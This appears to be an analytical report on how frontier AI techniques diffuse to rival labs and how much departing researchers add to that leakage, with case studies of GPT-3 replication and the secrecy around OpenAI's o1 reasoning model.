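# Independent replication of frontier AI techniques and how much departing researchers add to leakage

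## What a departing researcher could add to what rivals learn anyway

Frontier AI labs are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that can train the most capable AI systems. They compete partly by finding better ways to train and run these systems, which rivals may then learn from a paper, the product itself, gossip, or someone who changes jobs. The effect of job moves has become a practical question because politicians and commentators are discussing whether the state should take over or merge the labs, and some researchers would leave rather than work for the result. The harm from their leaving depends on what rivals would have learned without them.

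Consolidation means merging private frontier labs into one supervised entity, by law or under pressure. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examined plans to centralise Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work), and its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) examined a project shared between countries. State ownership has since entered mainstream politics. In June, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were both open to partial government ownership of AI companies. Schneier's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposed turning OpenAI and Anthropic into national labs if they fail financially, and in October *We Need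 to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) called for outright nationalisation. A full merger still looks unlikely in the near term. *Soft nationalization* predicts that the US government will add controls one at a time instead of founding a single project, and The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes the United States as some way from formal nationalisation, though a crisis could change that.

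A government takeover of an AI lab would depend on its researchers agreeing to stay. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who has a few years of technical experience at a frontier lab, argues that a government can seize chips and replace a chief executive but cannot make researchers turn up or try hard. Non-compete agreements do not bind researchers in California, so they can move to a rival at will. In jhallard's thought experiment of an escalating takeover, three or four senior people leave within a month, probably alignment researchers (who work on making models behave as intended) with strong convictions and enough money to quit. People who joined for the pay leave once their shares lose value. The Cairo Review raises a similar danger for China, where a nationalised lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind despite privileged access to state computing power.

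Both are mainly concerned with what the lab would lose. The number of researchers who leave does not show how much rivals would gain, because someone who retires takes nothing to a competitor, and someone whose method appeared in a paper last week takes little.

Most of the techniques in question concern large language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a large language model as an AI model trained on large amounts of text to perform language tasks such as writing, translating or summarising. Training compute is the computation used to make such a model, which developers often count in floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

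### How a technique reaches a rival

A technique can reach a rival through papers, the released model, the model's outputs, rumour, independent discovery, theft and job moves. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a series of research posts, groups these routes more broadly into publication, replication, theft, leaks and other means. The finer division helps here because it separates job moves from the six routes that don't require anyone to change employer.

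Papers describe a method in its inventors' own words, though perhaps without every setting rivals would need to make it work. Even if the lab publishes no paper, a released model shows rivals what can be done, which helps them decide where to spend their effort. If the weights are open, engineers can also study the model's internals. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, notes that weights can reveal some of the innovations that went into a model.

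Anyone who can query a closed-weight model can collect its answers and train another model to imitate them, which is called distillation. The imitator may acquire much of the original's ability without its developers learning the technique that produced it. Queries can also expose parts of the model itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that experts disagree widely about how plausible it is to infer a model's weights from its answers, but that researchers have already used ordinary customer access to recover one component of OpenAI's models, the embedding matrix (the table that turns pieces of text into numbers).

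Rumour covers what current employees let slip at conferences, at dinners and in group chats. Some slips are innocent, and skilled questioners draw out others by steering a friendly technical conversation towards what they want to know. Rivals can also discover a technique independently, because two labs that read the same earlier papers and face the same obstacle may well find the same way round it. Independent replication, in the strict sense, means reaching the same technique or capability without staff, code or documents from the originator, though the rival may have seen the finished product and been encouraged by it. The replication lag is the time from a technique's or model's first public appearance to a rival's comparable result.

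Brass-Gershovich and colleagues catalogue 44 ways of acquiring a lab's know-how without permission, from exposed passwords to microphones in meeting rooms. They include the risk from former employees, who they note may not even realise that what they take with them is proprietary. They also cite a 2025 US indictment of a man accused of uploading a technology company's confidential files and leaving to start a company. Controls on file transfers might stop a case like that one, but they wouldn't stop researchers from taking what they remember.

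The 20 experts RAND consulted thought attackers could easily get information through former employees. They rated this feasible even for the weakest class of attacker, roughly one person with some security training, a few days and $1,000. They were judging whether this works at all, so their ratings don't measure how much sooner a rival would have the technique. Even an easy route can add little if rivals are already learning the same things another way.

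### Which insights leak, and by which route

RAND's report has the most careful definition of what is leaking. It defines an algorithmic insight as a new technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system, for instance by making it more capable or cheaper to run. The definition includes both the idea and its working implementation, but excludes weights, raw datasets, chips and whatever the whole field already knows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort insights by the stage at which they apply. The transformer, the network design behind most modern language models, is a training insight. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to steer a model after its main training, is a post-training insight. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text quickly and a larger one checks it, is an inference insight because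 it applies when the model is in use.

Six properties affect how an insight leaks and how much it is worth to whoever gets it. The questions in the table below follow RAND, and the last column applies them to departing researchers.

| Property | Question | Bearing on departures |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How much would someone have to carry away? | One person can remember a short trick, but hardly a pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code |
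| Access | How many employees need it for their work? | Wide access means more potential leavers who know it |
| Medium | Does it sit in code, documents, weights or people's heads? | Know-how that exists only in heads moves when people do |
| Observability | Can outsiders infer it from the system's behaviour or from published results? | If they can, a leaver has less to add |
| Transferability | Does it work on other models, hardware and tasks? | A leaver's knowledge may not fit the new employer's systems |
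| Shelf life | How long before it goes stale or someone else finds it? | A short life leaves little time for a leaver to make a difference |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat the first four as security properties and the other two as affecting an insight's value to an adversary. For departures, shelf life should matter as much as the first four, because it includes the time until another party finds the insight independently. They put that time at weeks for some innovations and years for others.

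A departing researcher adds less when rivals can already observe an insight in the released product. RAND's example of a visible insight is the concept of a reasoning model, a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Users could see the effect as soon as OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, and rivals had their own reasoning models within five months. The report's example of an invisible insight is a subtle training trick that leaves no obvious trace in the finished system. Some insights fall in between, such as a model's architecture, which outsiders can partly infer from benchmark scores, outputs and response times. One product can contain insights of every kind. A researcher who left the day after o1 launched would have added almost nothing to the public knowledge that reasoning models work, but might have added a great deal about how to train one.

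Departures could matter more for large, untidy bodies of practice than for compact ideas, which can easily leak in other ways. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. The attention mechanism at the heart of the transformer was one of the most consequential ideas in the field, and it is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a glimpse of a screen can be enough for some insights. A departing researcher can easily pass on such an idea, but it can also spread by rumour, so it is hard to say that the departure was decisive. Large bodies of practice cannot be passed on in a short conversation, and much of that practice is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down or cannot fully write down. jhallard thinks that much of the labs' most valuable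 intellectual property is tacit, and a government could not seize it for the same reason that a rival could not copy it from a file.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that a stolen method is valuable only to an organisation with enough compute, data and engineering talent to use it, although a thief without these could sell it to an organisation that has them. Where a departing researcher goes therefore matters as much as the departure itself. After a merger of the American labs, the worrying destinations would be well-equipped companies abroad and any domestic firm that stayed out of the merger and could still buy chips.

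### Marginal leakage as a difference between two dates

Marginal leakage is how much sooner, or more completely, rivals learn a technique because a researcher left. For a given technique, rival and standard of success, such as a particular test score, we can measure it as the time between when the rival reaches that standard after the researcher leaves and when the rival would have reached it had the researcher stayed.

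Suppose a lab invents a method in January, one of its inventors joins a competitor in March, and the competitor has the method working in June. If the competitor would otherwise have had it working in August, the marginal leakage is two months. Neither the five months from invention to working copy nor the three months the new hire spent getting the method to run measures this. The same comparison applies to how complete the copy is, since the competitor may have a rough version on the same day with or without the hire, but a polished version six months sooner with the hire. If the competitor would never have got the method working without the hire, the loss can't be expressed as a number of months.

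The idea resembles what Bengio and colleagues call marginal risk, the extra risk from releasing a model beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Both compare the actual world with one that did not happen. Nobody can observe the August date in the example, so cases in which a technique spread with no known job move are valuable because they give some idea of how long a technique takes to spread without one.

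The effects of policy can also be measured in time. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, concludes that export controls and similar tools can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently, and the same is probably true of retaining researchers. Even short delays may matter. jhallard put the American lead over Chinese labs at about seven months in early 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that pace, one month of algorithmic progress across the whole field reduces the compute needed by roughly 8%. A single technique could save far less or far more.

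### An illustrative model of the wait

A simple model shows how departures and the other channels combine. Suppose that all channels other than departures deliver a technique to a given rival at a constant rate of a per month, and that departures deliver it at a rate of d per month. Suppose also that the two are independent and that either is enough by itself. The chance that neither has delivered by month t is then e^(−at) × e^(−dt), or e^(−(a+d)t), and the expected wait is

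1/(a + d) months.

Without departures the expected wait would be 1/a. Expected marginal leakage is the difference, 1/a − 1/(a + d).

If a = 1/4 and d = 1/12 per month, the rival waits 4 months on average without departures. With them, the combined rate is 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3, so the average wait falls to 3 months and the expected marginal leakage is one month. The probability that the rival learns the technique from a departing researcher first is d/(a + d), or one in four. When that happens, the rival gains 4 months on average. In the other three cases out of four, the technique arrives by another route first and the departing researcher makes no difference. The expected gain is therefore a quarter of 4 months, or one month.

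These rates are invented to show the arithmetic and are not estimates. In the formula, the same rate of departures matters more when the other channels are slow, as they would be if labs stopped publishing and releasing their models. Researchers already change jobs, so d is above zero today, and the effect of a merger is the change it makes to d. A merger could raise d for some rivals and lower it for others. A move from Anthropic to OpenAI carries knowledge between competitors now and would be an internal transfer after the merger, while moves to foreign labs or new start-ups might become more common. A merger would probably also cause many people to leave within a short period, which a constant rate describes badly.

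The model's main weakness is that it treats the channels as substitutes, when a rival may need a new hire to make a published paper usable. At the opposite extreme, a rival would need both the paper and a person who knows how to apply it, and would have to wait for whichever came later. With the same rates, that wait averages 4 + 12 − 3 = 13 months. Without any departures it would never end, whereas in the first version departures shortened the wait by one month.

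Real techniques presumably lie between these extremes, because good engineers can often recover missing know-how by trial and error if they have the time and the chips. AI may change how long that takes. jhallard concedes that every frontier lab is trying to automate its research and that the number of irreplaceable people may shrink faster than anyone expects. A rival whose AI systems can run the experiments has less need to hire someone who remembers which ones failed.

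## GPT-3: two years from publication to a successful copy

On 28 May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, or weights, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. The paper described the architecture and the main training settings. OpenAI did not release the weights or the training code. Customers could use the model only through an API, which passes their text to the model and returns its answer, so anyone who wanted their own GPT-3 had to train one. The case therefore gives some idea of how fast a technique spreads when rivals have a published description but no model to download.

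Ben Cottier, then at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, spent about 500 hours, most of them in 2022, working out who had successfully copied GPT-3 and how. His series *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* covers nine models, including GPT-3. He drew on public documents and on interviews or emails with about 30 people, roughly 17 of whom had worked on large language models. Many of his estimates are rough, with 90% intervals that often span a factor of ten.

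### What Cottier counts as a copy

*Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models* defines a "GPT-3-like" model as a dense network (one that uses all its weights on every piece of text) trained with at least 10^23 floating-point operations to predict text. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23. Seven of the nine models qualify. The exceptions are PanGu-α, from a Chinese collaboration that included Huawei, and GPT-NeoX-20B, from the independent research collective EleutherAI.

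Cottier distinguishes three ways a second developer can arrive at such a model. Replication means training a model from scratch that has the same architecture as an existing one and scores within 2% of it on the same benchmarks, a threshold he admits is somewhat arbitrary. Incremental research means making a relatively small change to an existing method and producing something comparable or better. In multiple discovery, two developers reach the same result independently, probably with help from the same earlier work.

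Cottier's definition of replication is looser than that of strict independent replication, which rules out using the originator's documents. A copy of GPT-3 built from OpenAI's paper would count as a replication under his definition, but not as an independent one. Only multiple discovery would meet the strict standard, and Cottier doubts it played much part. No other developer announced a GPT-3-like model for a year after the paper, which was long enough to start and finish one in response.

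### Who caught up, and when

Cottier's estimates for some of the main models are below. The months run from the GPT-3 paper to the end of each model's training.

| Model | Developer | Training finished | Months after GPT-3 paper | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | 7 | Better |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | June 2021 | About 12 | Similar |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | July 2021 | About 14 | Better |
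| PaLM | Google | November 2021 | About 18 | Better |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | January 2022 | 20 | Worse |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | 20 (published after 23) | Similar on benchmarks |

DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, beat the best earlier results on about four-fifths of the tasks DeepMind tried. Cottier thinks DeepMind built it unusually quickly for so large a jump in compute and engineering. DeepMind kept Gopher private for a year after training it, so the gap looked much longer to the public. If GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, as Cottier guesses, OpenAI's actual lead over DeepMind was about 14 months.

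Companies that could match GPT-3 had little reason to copy it exactly, since a better model, or one in another language, attracts more attention and is easier to publish. Cottier classes all nine GPT-3-like models that preceded OPT-175B as incremental research. Meta, however, wanted a copy. Its researchers complained in *OPT* (2022) that restricted access had kept others from studying how large language models work. They set out to roughly match GPT-3's size and performance and share the result with researchers.

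The 23 months to OPT-175B are a poor measure of how hard GPT-3 was to copy. Cottier estimates that Meta took only 78 days from starting the project to having a trained model, including 33 days of training. Meta must have started nearly a year and a half after GPT-3 appeared, and it published about four months after training ended. An earlier attempt would probably have taken longer than 78 days, though, because Meta would have had slower chips and less free software to build on.

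OPT-175B also barely qualified as a copy. It averaged about 2% below GPT-3 on the 14 benchmarks where both had scores. After a reader pointed out that practitioners found it much worse in use, Cottier replied that he would probably no longer call it a successful replication. If he is right, nobody had deliberately replicated GPT-3 by the time his survey ended in September 2022, although several companies had built better models.

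### What the copy cost

Cottier estimates that the compute for the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 (90% interval $5–33 million) and $1.7 million for OPT-175B ($1.5–2.3 million). Including experiments and failed attempts, the totals are about $49 million and $6 million. He counts 25 people on OpenAI's core team and 11 on Meta's, based on the contributor lists in the two papers.

Most of the saving came from hardware. Meta used Nvidia's A100 chip, which can be up to six times as efficient for this work as the V100 that OpenAI had. Meta also seems to have kept its chips busier. Cottier cites reported figures of 47% of theoretical speed for OPT-175B and 21% for GPT-3, though he is unsure that developers measure this the same way.

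A developer who started slightly later could have saved more by using a better recipe. In March 2022 DeepMind researchers published new scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from its size and the amount of text it trains on. For a model with N parameters and D tokens (pieces of text), they estimated the error L as

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives an error of about 2.00. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, or 3.15 × 10^23 in total. Cottier found that a model with only 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.17 trillion tokens, should reach the same error with 1.05 × 10^23 operations, a third as many. He notes that equal error does not guarantee equal ability on particular tasks. A departing researcher could easily remember to train smaller models on more text, and use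 that insight at a new employer to make a copy with much less computation. DeepMind's paper made the insight public, so knowing it gave departing researchers no advantage after March 2022.

Cottier also modelled how far skill can replace money. His formula for the total compute budget B, with the symbols slightly changed, is

B = K × Q × p × r / U.

Q is the number of operations in the final run, p is the list price per operation, and r is the fraction of that price the developer pays. U is the fraction of the chips' theoretical speed that the engineers achieve. K is the project's total compute, including tests and failed runs, divided by the compute in the final run.

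For GPT-3 on A100 chips, Q × p is about $0.8 million. A leading lab that owns its chips (r = 0.3), runs them at half their theoretical speed (U = 0.5) and spends as much on everything else as on the final run (K = 2) would pay about $1 million. A less experienced team renting chips at a discount (r = 0.63), with U = 0.3 and K = 5, would pay about $8.6 million. Cottier concludes, in round numbers, that only the top three to seven labs could have replicated GPT-3 in May 2022 on a compute budget of $2 million. With $10 million, about four people could have done it if they had two years of full-time experience between them with models of at least a billion parameters.

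The formula provides one way to estimate the value of a departing researcher. If someone who had worked on GPT-3 joined the less experienced team and reduced K from 5 to 2 by telling them which experiments to skip, the team's bill would fall from $8.6 million to about $3.4 million. These savings are hypothetical, but they could make the difference between a small start-up being able to afford the project and not. A large company could pay either bill, so it would mainly save the time it would otherwise have spent on failed runs.

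### Why compute came first and insight last

Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, ranks access to compute as the main obstacle to building a GPT-3-like model, followed by engineering expertise. Every developer that succeeded had millions of dollars to spend on compute, which he estimates made up 87% of the combined cost of compute and salaries. He concedes that this comparison undervalues talent, because good engineers can be hard to find even when their pay is a small part of the budget.

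The failed attempts support Cottier's ranking. EleutherAI tried to replicate GPT-3 using chips that the cloud company CoreWeave provided for free, but it didn't have enough of them. The model it ended up with had 20 billion parameters and performed much worse than GPT-3. Sid Black, the main contributor, told Cottier there was a 40–50% chance that the team had the necessary skill and lacked only compute. Cottier suspects this is too optimistic, because a full-scale attempt would have raised problems the team never faced. PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3 but was trained with about a sixth of the compute. Its developers may have run out of time or money, or hit a technical fault they couldn't fix.

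Expertise mattered because GPT-3 does not fit on one chip. At the usual precision, its weights take up about 350 gigabytes, and the best chip of 2022 held 80. Engineers had to split the model across many machines and keep them all working. People who had trained such models told Cottier that this is a different skill from designing a network, and that universities struggle to hire people who have it. Only labs with teams of ten or more succeeded in copying GPT-3, with the possible exception of BLOOM, an open collaboration led by the company Hugging Face.

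Cottier considers discovering new algorithms a lesser obstacle, because a developer with the GPT-3 paper had no major insight left to find. All the projects he studied in depth published their architecture and training settings. He estimates that disclosing all the settings saves a copyist about 8% of the compute (90% interval 1–20%), because the copyist doesn't have to search for good values.

In a later study, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. According to Robotics and Automation News, they also concluded that compute drives progress more than companies' secret techniques do. This doesn't show that secrets are unimportant while they last, because a technique that spreads quickly soon becomes part of the progress that all developers share.

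The ranking also changes for the richest rivals. Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers, and Cottier thinks they mainly lacked the conviction that very large language models were worth building. They therefore lacked an insight, though a simple one. Since a departing researcher's knowledge is most dangerous at a well-equipped company, their case is more relevant to departures than EleutherAI's.

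### How open tools lowered the barrier

OpenAI did not release the software it used to train GPT-3, but others wrote their own and gave it away. Nvidia had published Megatron-LM, code for training large models across many chips, in September 2019. In April 2021 its developers described how to combine several ways of dividing the work so that training could run on thousands of chips. Microsoft released a similar tool, DeepSpeed. Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and the BLOOM team all built on Megatron-LM. Black found both tools frustrating and slow to adapt, but was glad to have them.

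Cottier calls this process a diffusion cascade, in which the spread of tools, datasets, smaller models and published details makes it easier for others to reproduce a closed model. He rates tools as the most important, followed by the details that build up across many papers. EleutherAI assembled a large public dataset, the Pile, for its own attempt to replicate GPT-3, and Meta then used part of it to train OPT-175B.

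The cascade weakens the case for guarding any one person or file. Much of the know-how in Megatron-LM is the kind a rival might otherwise have hired an engineer to supply. By 2022, a newcomer could download it without help from anyone who had worked on GPT-3.

### How much sooner rivals moved because of GPT-3

The two-year lag leaves out the effect of GPT-3 on rivals that were already building language models. To estimate it, Cottier first asked when the field would have expected a model of GPT-3's size. He combined three answers. The average trend in training compute pointed to a date 25 months after GPT-3's actual publication, and he gave this a weight of 30%. The upper edge of the trend, which better represents the most expensive projects, pointed to a date only 2 months after, with a weight of 50%. A researcher at an AI safety lab thought GPT-3 had pushed other labs forward by about a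 year, which got the remaining 20%. The weighted average is

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months,

or about 11 months early (90% interval 5–17). He attributes this mostly to OpenAI's willingness to pay for the compute.

The overall estimate depends heavily on how the methods are weighted. The method Cottier trusted most gives 2 months. The 25-month figure is an average that includes a 75-month outlier, and without that outlier the overall estimate drops to about 9 months.

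He then estimated how much knowledge of GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models. He started from the 11 months and lowered the estimate to 6 (90% interval 1–18), partly because Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not a surprise. He also reasoned that interest in such models had been growing at the top labs since about 2018. He used the same 6 months as his estimate of how long another developer would have taken to discover a comparable model if OpenAI had published nothing. Because both figures rest on the same judgement, neither confirms the other.

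Other observers were more surprised than Turc. Gwern wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that most people, Gwern included, had not expected such an increase in size to keep improving results. GPT-3 was therefore valuable as an existence proof. Before it, a lab that spent millions of dollars on a much larger model risked finding that the extra size achieved little.

Publicity seems to have spread news of GPT-3 more effectively than the paper did. OpenAI deliberately wrote the paper in a dull style and skipped its usual blog post. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed low for about six weeks, then rose sharply in mid-July 2020, when early users of the API posted examples of the model writing working code. Cottier ranks this publicity first among the factors that accelerated the development of GPT-3-like models. Specialists at DeepMind and Google hardly needed social media to learn about the paper,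 though the excitement may have helped them win over their managers.

### What the case can say about departures

Cottier did not study the effect of departing staff. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* leaves out leaks by employees because they did not seem to have mattered so far, and recommends them as a topic for later research. Anthropic, some of whose founders co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, is not among the nine cases.

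His categories would also tend to hide the effect of departures. He classifies each case by the final means through which a developer obtained a model and treats anything that helped as a separate factor. If a former OpenAI engineer had helped a rival train its own version of GPT-3, the result would count as replication or incremental research. So even if these routes predominated, departures could have mattered a great deal or not at all.

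Current employees also passed on some know-how. Stella Biderman, a leading contributor to GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier that the team spent a lot of time talking to researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere to learn as much as it could. Even if a merged lab lost no staff, it would still have to decide whether to allow such conversations.

Only one job move in Cottier's account bears directly on the timing. Geoffrey Irving left OpenAI for DeepMind in October 2019 and became the last author of the Gopher paper. Irving told Cottier that DeepMind's team started scaling up language models for alignment research soon after he moved, and that GPT-3 later "did add an organizational push". DeepMind then became the first company to surpass GPT-3.

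A new colleague from OpenAI may have sped up DeepMind's work, but this sequence is equally consistent with DeepMind hiring someone for work it already meant to do. Nothing in Cottier's account suggests that Irving passed on confidential information, and a researcher's general enthusiasm for large models is not a trade secret. We also can't use Google to show how DeepMind would have progressed without the hire. PaLM finished training 11 months after Gopher, but Cottier attributes the delay to Google's lower interest in scaling, which could have had many causes.

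Irving did not specify whether the push from GPT-3 came from inside knowledge before publication, from the paper, or from the excitement that followed, and Cottier could not separate these in his six-month estimate. Some unknown part of the six months could therefore be marginal leakage, since people who changed jobs are one possible source of inside knowledge.

If GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, someone who left OpenAI then could have told a rival up to seven months before the paper came out on 28 May 2020 that the model worked. After that the news was public, and a leaver could help only with the engineering. The closest thing to an estimate of that help is Cottier's guess that the lack of public training code delayed Meta by about two weeks and EleutherAI by about two months. A former employee would remember less than the code contains, but could also help find out why a training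 run had failed.

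## OpenAI's o1 before its release: a method rivals did not copy

Rivals had a published description of GPT-3, but for almost ten months they had little more than rumours about o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The press first reported on the project, then called Q*, in November 2023, and OpenAI released o1 on 12 September 2024 (Metz, 2024). Several well-known researchers left OpenAI in between, at least two of them for Anthropic, yet no rival released a comparable model in that time. The period is a rough natural experiment in how much rumours and departures help rivals before a product is released.

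### What outsiders could learn

In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had written to the company's board about a powerful discovery, called Q*, shortly before it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. One source said Q* could solve maths problems only at grade-school level, but that this had made researchers very optimistic. Reuters could not obtain the letter or verify what Q* could do. The story spread anyway, and by the next morning Fortune had published its own version, Hetzner's *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (2023).

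OpenAI then released no reasoning model for months. In July 2024, Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) pointed out that OpenAI's latest product was GPT-4o, which combined text and images in new ways, and that human-like reasoning was still some way off. At that point, executives at rival labs who had ignored the rumours had little reason to regret it.

That same month, Reuters' *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024) gave the first real clues to the method. Strawberry, the new name for Q*, involved a special kind of post-training, which one source compared to a technique that Stanford researchers had published in 2022. Two people had seen demonstrations in which the system answered science and maths questions that no commercial model could. OpenAI had also been telling developers and other outsiders that much better reasoning was on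 the way. The internal document that Reuters saw described Strawberry's purpose but did not explain how it worked.

A careful reader at a rival lab would therefore have known by mid-July roughly which line of research to pursue. That left two months before the release, less than the 78 days Meta had needed to train its copy of GPT-3 working from OpenAI's paper.

### How OpenAI kept the project quiet

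One of Reuters' sources said that how Strawberry worked was a tightly kept secret even inside OpenAI. According to a later Financial Times story, summarised in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), OpenAI used a system called "tenting", under which only staff admitted to a project received information about it. For o1, this applied to code, data and even conversations between teams. McKay, in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, adds that only cleared employees could discuss o1 in shared office space. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing". The secrecy made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development.

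McKay dates the start of the security changes to the summer of 2024. If the tents were among those changes, they came too late to limit what the people who left that spring had learned. Reuters' account suggests that OpenAI was guarding the method by July at the latest, but it's unclear how strict the company was before then.

Even so, the o1 team worried about leaks. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, a podcast interview, Brown recalled that when people online began asking chatbots how many r's are in "strawberry", the team feared the code name had leaked. As far as they know, it was a coincidence.

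### Who left, and what they had worked on

The best-known departures came from OpenAI's safety staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, told Goldman (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained by August. jhallard expects such people to be the first to leave a nationalised lab.

Safety researchers can still know a lot about reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, which OpenAI published in May 2023, describes checking each step of a model's mathematical reasoning. The technique appealed to alignment researchers because it rewards a model for following reasoning that people endorse. Four of the paper's ten authors had left OpenAI by late August 2024. OpenAI later published a list of everyone who contributed to o1, which helps show how close those four had been to the project.

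| Researcher | Left OpenAI | Went to | Link to reasoning work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | May 2024 | His own company | Co-author with Lightman; "foundational" contributor to o1 |
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | Anthropic | Co-author with Lightman; not credited on o1 |
| John Schulman | August 2024 | Anthropic | Co-author with Lightman; not credited on o1 |
| Yuri Burda | By August 2024 | Not reported | Co-author with Lightman; not credited on o1 |
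| Jonathan Uesato | By August 2024 | Not reported | Credited on o1 for safety evaluations |

Fortune (2024) reported the destinations in October. Goldman names five more researchers who left (Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Steven Bills and Todor Markov), none of whom OpenAI credits on o1. So two of the ten researchers worked on the model, and only Sutskever was among the 21 people OpenAI calls foundational.

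The count of two departed contributors is a minimum, because journalists write about prominent people and less prominent contributors may have left unreported. Uncredited employees could also have learned a good deal about o1 from colleagues, at least before OpenAI restricted internal discussion of the project.

### The pieces already in print

OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. This technique already existed, as did large language models and test-time computation, which gives a model more time and computing power to work on a problem before it answers. According to TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you*, the 2023 breakthrough combined all three.

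Reuters' source compared Strawberry to a 2022 method called *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. A model writes out its reasoning on many problems. When it gets an answer wrong, the researchers give it the correct answer and ask it for reasoning that leads there. They then train the model on the reasoning that reached correct answers, and repeat the process. The method only works if the model can already reason a little. GPT-2 could not reason well enough to begin, even on arithmetic.

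Lightman and colleagues added a way to judge each step of the reasoning. They paid people to label 800,000 steps in solutions to maths problems as right, wrong or neutral, and trained a second model to predict the labels. Using that model to select from many attempted solutions gave a correct one for 78% of the problems in a hard test set. OpenAI released all the labels. The researchers deliberately did not train the problem-solving model with reinforcement learning, but they called doing so "a natural next step" in a paper that rivals could read sixteen months before o1 came out.

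More relevant research appeared in 2024. In February, the Chinese lab DeepSeek published *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that needs less computing power, and used it to improve a model's maths. In June, *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) presented a way to label each reasoning step automatically, avoiding the expense of having experts do it by hand.

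### Why nobody had put them together at scale

Some of the published evidence was discouraging. In March 2024, Havrilla, Du and colleagues tried something close to the obvious approach in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, a study led from Meta. They gave a model a reward of 1 whenever its final answer to a maths word problem was correct. This is a simple case of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which means rewarding answers that a program can check. They also tried a simpler method, expert iteration, in which the model answers each question many times and then trains on its correct answers.

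Expert iteration worked best, but it raised accuracy on grade-school problems only from 41% to about 48% for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 48% to 53% for one with 13 billion. Havrilla and colleagues concluded that the models barely explored beyond solutions they could already produce. A research manager could reasonably have read this as a reason to use the chips for something else. But the models were small, and the limitation in *STaR* suggests that a stronger starting model might have improved more. Testing that took far more compute, which only a few companies had.

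OpenAI's own researchers did not find the method obvious either. Brown told Sequoia Capital that years of research went into o1 and that much of it failed. The team wanted a model that would notice its mistakes and backtrack, and discussed ways to achieve this. Eventually they tried letting the model think for longer, as a baseline, and the behaviour emerged by itself. Lightman recalled that the decisive training run came after "a bunch of fixes and changes and whatnot". Brown also said that a simple idea can take a lot of work to scale up.

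A departing researcher could therefore have taken both the conclusion and the fixes. The conclusion, that reinforcement learning on long chains of thought keeps producing gains if you push it further, can be stated in one sentence. The fixes are the kind of tacit knowledge that only people close to the work would have.

Other labs may also have been unwilling to commit the resources. OpenAI had to divert scarce chips and people to o1, and Lightman told TechCrunch that management agreed once the team had shown its evidence. Rivals without that evidence had to decide based on rumours. Some former employees said that competing labs could not always invest so heavily in an idea.

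Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, cites an unnamed source, whom Greenblatt considers credible, as saying that OpenAI had the improvements behind o1 for some time before releasing it. According to this source, OpenAI's employees believed the other top labs had worked out something similar, but those labs were well behind, so the release helped competitors much more than OpenAI had expected. Greenblatt concludes that secrecy had worked surprisingly well, given how much the press had reported. A reader asked what rivals could have learned from the release that they didn't know from the rumours. The reply was that being able to use the model helped a lot, and that until then rivals had been unsure how important the work was.

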